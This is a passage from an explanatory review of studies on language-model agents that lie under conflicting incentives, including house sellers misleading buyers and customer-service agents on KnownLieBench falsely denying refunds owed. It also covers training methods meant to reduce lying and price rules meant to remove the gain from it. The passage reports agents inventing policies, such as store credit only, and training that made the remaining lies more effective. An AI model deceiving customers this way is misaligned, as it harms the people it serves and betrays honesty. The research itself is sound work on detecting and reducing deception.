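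The model rewarded only for the task also scored 0.40 on task reward, so the table doesn't show that honesty caused the loss. Something else in this kind of training may have lowered performance. Imitating filtered conversations cut deception by about 40% and left task reward unchanged, so a developer who cares about both could reasonably prefer it to the run with the lowest deception.

It is also unclear whether the seller learned to report whatever facts it has or only to repeat the facts about this house. Abdulhai and colleagues varied what the buyer wanted but kept the five facts about the house fixed, so a model could score well by learning to say that the house is small and the neighbourhood noisy. Testing the model on different houses would show which it had learned. The training and test conversations came from the same task, so the results also don't show whether the model would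 be honest when selling something else.

Asking models to be honest did not reliably work. When Abdulhai and colleagues told larger models to be truthful, misalignment on the housing task fell from 0.40 to 0.33 for one and rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for another. Ordinary training on human feedback, which rewards a model for approval, also had mixed effects. On the housing task, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B model had a misalignment score of 0.67, against 0.20 for the base model. On nutrition advice, the same training lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.33.

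### Paying for the outcome a customer is owed

None of these experiments checked whether a model that made a false statement could have given the correct answer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that does. A model plays a customer-service agent in one of eight settings, such as refunds, insurance claims or vehicle recalls. It first answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to under a written policy, and only the cases it answers correctly count. In the main condition, the instructions then say that the company wants to avoid paying, but they don't mention lying.

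Lying rates varied widely across 18 models. With a moderately trusting customer, GPT-5.5 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 lied in under 2% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52%. Without the pressure, no model in the published comparison lied in more than about 2% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, which lied about half the time under pressure, became the main subject of the training experiment.

The researchers rewarded the model's attempts in two ways. The *outcome reward* depended on what the agent finally did, which a program read from the simulated system. One version rewarded giving customers what they were owed, and another rewarded the result the company preferred. The *lie-label reward* depended on whether GPT-5.1 had found a false claim in the conversation. One version rewarded conversations with a false claim, and another rewarded conversations without one.

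The experiments used three training methods. The first trained the model to imitate the best of several attempts, and the second trained it to prefer better attempts to worse ones. The third, GRPO, rewarded new attempts over 50 training steps, using only the outcome reward. The table gives the lying rate under pressure for the versions that favoured honesty, on cases outside the training set.

| Reward and method | Before | After | Change, with 95% interval |
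| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome, imitation of best attempts | 51% | 40% | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| Outcome, preferences | 51% | 45% | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| Outcome, GRPO | 51% | 49% | −2 (−10 to +6) |
| Lie label, imitation of best attempts | 47% | 45% | −2 (−11 to +6) |
| Lie label, preferences | 47% | 46% | −1 (−10 to +7) |

Only the first change is clear. The study made 14 such comparisons, including two further versions of a larger Qwen model trained for honesty and seven versions trained in the company's favour. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one change this clear about 6% of the time. However, all seven versions trained for honesty lied slightly less than the model they started from, while the seven trained in the company's favour lied about as often or more.

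The reward that reduced lying most depended on whether the agent gave customers what they were owed, not on whether it lied. An agent that issues a refund has no reason to invent a policy against it. In one case, the untrained model told a customer who was closing an account that refunds could go only to store credit. After training, it refunded the card and made no false claim. The company loses money because it now pays refunds that the untrained model withheld. Since the training was meant to make the agent issue these refunds, the study has no separate measure of task success to compare with the gain in honesty.

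The lie-label reward may have failed partly because about 70% of the untrained model's attempts already passed as honest, while 49% gave the customer what was owed. Imitating the attempts that pass changes a model less when most of its attempts already do. The label is also imperfect, as human reviewers rejected about 9% of the judge's findings of lies. The same judge supplied both the training signal and the final measurement.

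Training a model to imitate attempts chosen using the lie label also made its remaining lies more effective. In conversations without pressure, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 76%, whether the training favoured honesty or the company, so the direction of the reward doesn't explain the rise. The size of the increase is uncertain, with an interval from 11 to more than 60 points. Still, a trainer who counts only how often a model lies could miss this kind of change.

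Miceli-Barone and colleagues' sellers became less honest when rewarded for profit, but in this experiment, rewarding the company's preferred outcome didn't clearly increase lying. This doesn't show that company-first rewards are safe. Only 10% of the untrained model's attempts reached the preferred outcome, so there were few successes to imitate, and the training was short. The experimenters warn that longer or stronger training might give a different result.

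### Which results test an incentive-compatible design

The profit rewards make dishonesty optimal in many bargains, so experiments with them test whether agents learn to be dishonest when it is profitable. The sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained did learn this, but they went too far and lost profitable sales. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues studied a different flaw in their experiment, a reward that doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

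If the listener believes the seller and the reward contains nothing else, the belief reward makes honesty optimal, and the seller does best by telling the buyer all five facts. If a visit by the buyer also earns points, whether honesty is optimal depends on the weights. Suppose a false claim about the backyard wins a visit worth 0.3, and the seller sends four messages. Before rescaling, one extra wrong belief adds 1/4 to the misalignment, so the trainer has to weight the penalty by more than 1.2 to make the lie reduce the seller's total reward. In a conversation of ten messages, the same false belief adds only 1/10, so the weight has to exceed 3. A trainer could keep the required weight from rising with the length of the conversation by counting wrong beliefs without dividing by the number of messages.

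The lie-label reward makes honesty optimal to the extent that the judge labels lies correctly. The outcome reward reduced lying by removing the gain from it, but it doesn't make honesty strictly better, because an agent that lies during the conversation and then pays the refund earns as much as an honest one.

All these honesty rewards are penalties or graded answers that rely on facts the trainer already knows. None of the four studies trained a model under rules that make honesty the best strategy when nobody can check the private fact. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a model can learn to stop lying when an overseer knows the truth, not about whether it would learn honesty from VCG payments or a fixed price.

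Miceli-Barone and colleagues could have tested a fixed price, because their sellers' limits are never above the middle of the price range and their buyers' limits are never below it. If the rules fixed the price of rice at $2.10, every pair would trade and neither side could gain by lying about its limit. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the two ranges overlap. Together, the two sides would keep the whole gap between their limits, whereas the CISPO network that bargained with itself kept 83% of it when only the buyer knew both limits.

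A fixed price would also keep working after training ends. If an agent trained with a lie penalty joins a market that splits the difference, its owner earns 20 cents less per sale than the owner of an agent that claims $1.40, so the first owner has a reason to replace it. Under the fixed price, the two owners earn the same. With real goods, the ranges usually overlap and a fixed price blocks some worthwhile sales, as the earlier table of bargaining rules showed.

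Changing the price rule doesn't help with every lie. A house seller who claims that a noisy street is quiet still wins visits under any price rule. But the buyer will hear the traffic, and a customer can check a claim about refunds against the policy, so a marketplace that paid for such checks could keep penalizing false claims after training. Buyers never learn a seller's reservation price this way. Penalties therefore suit claims that someone can later check, while private costs and limits call for rules that remove the gain from lying.
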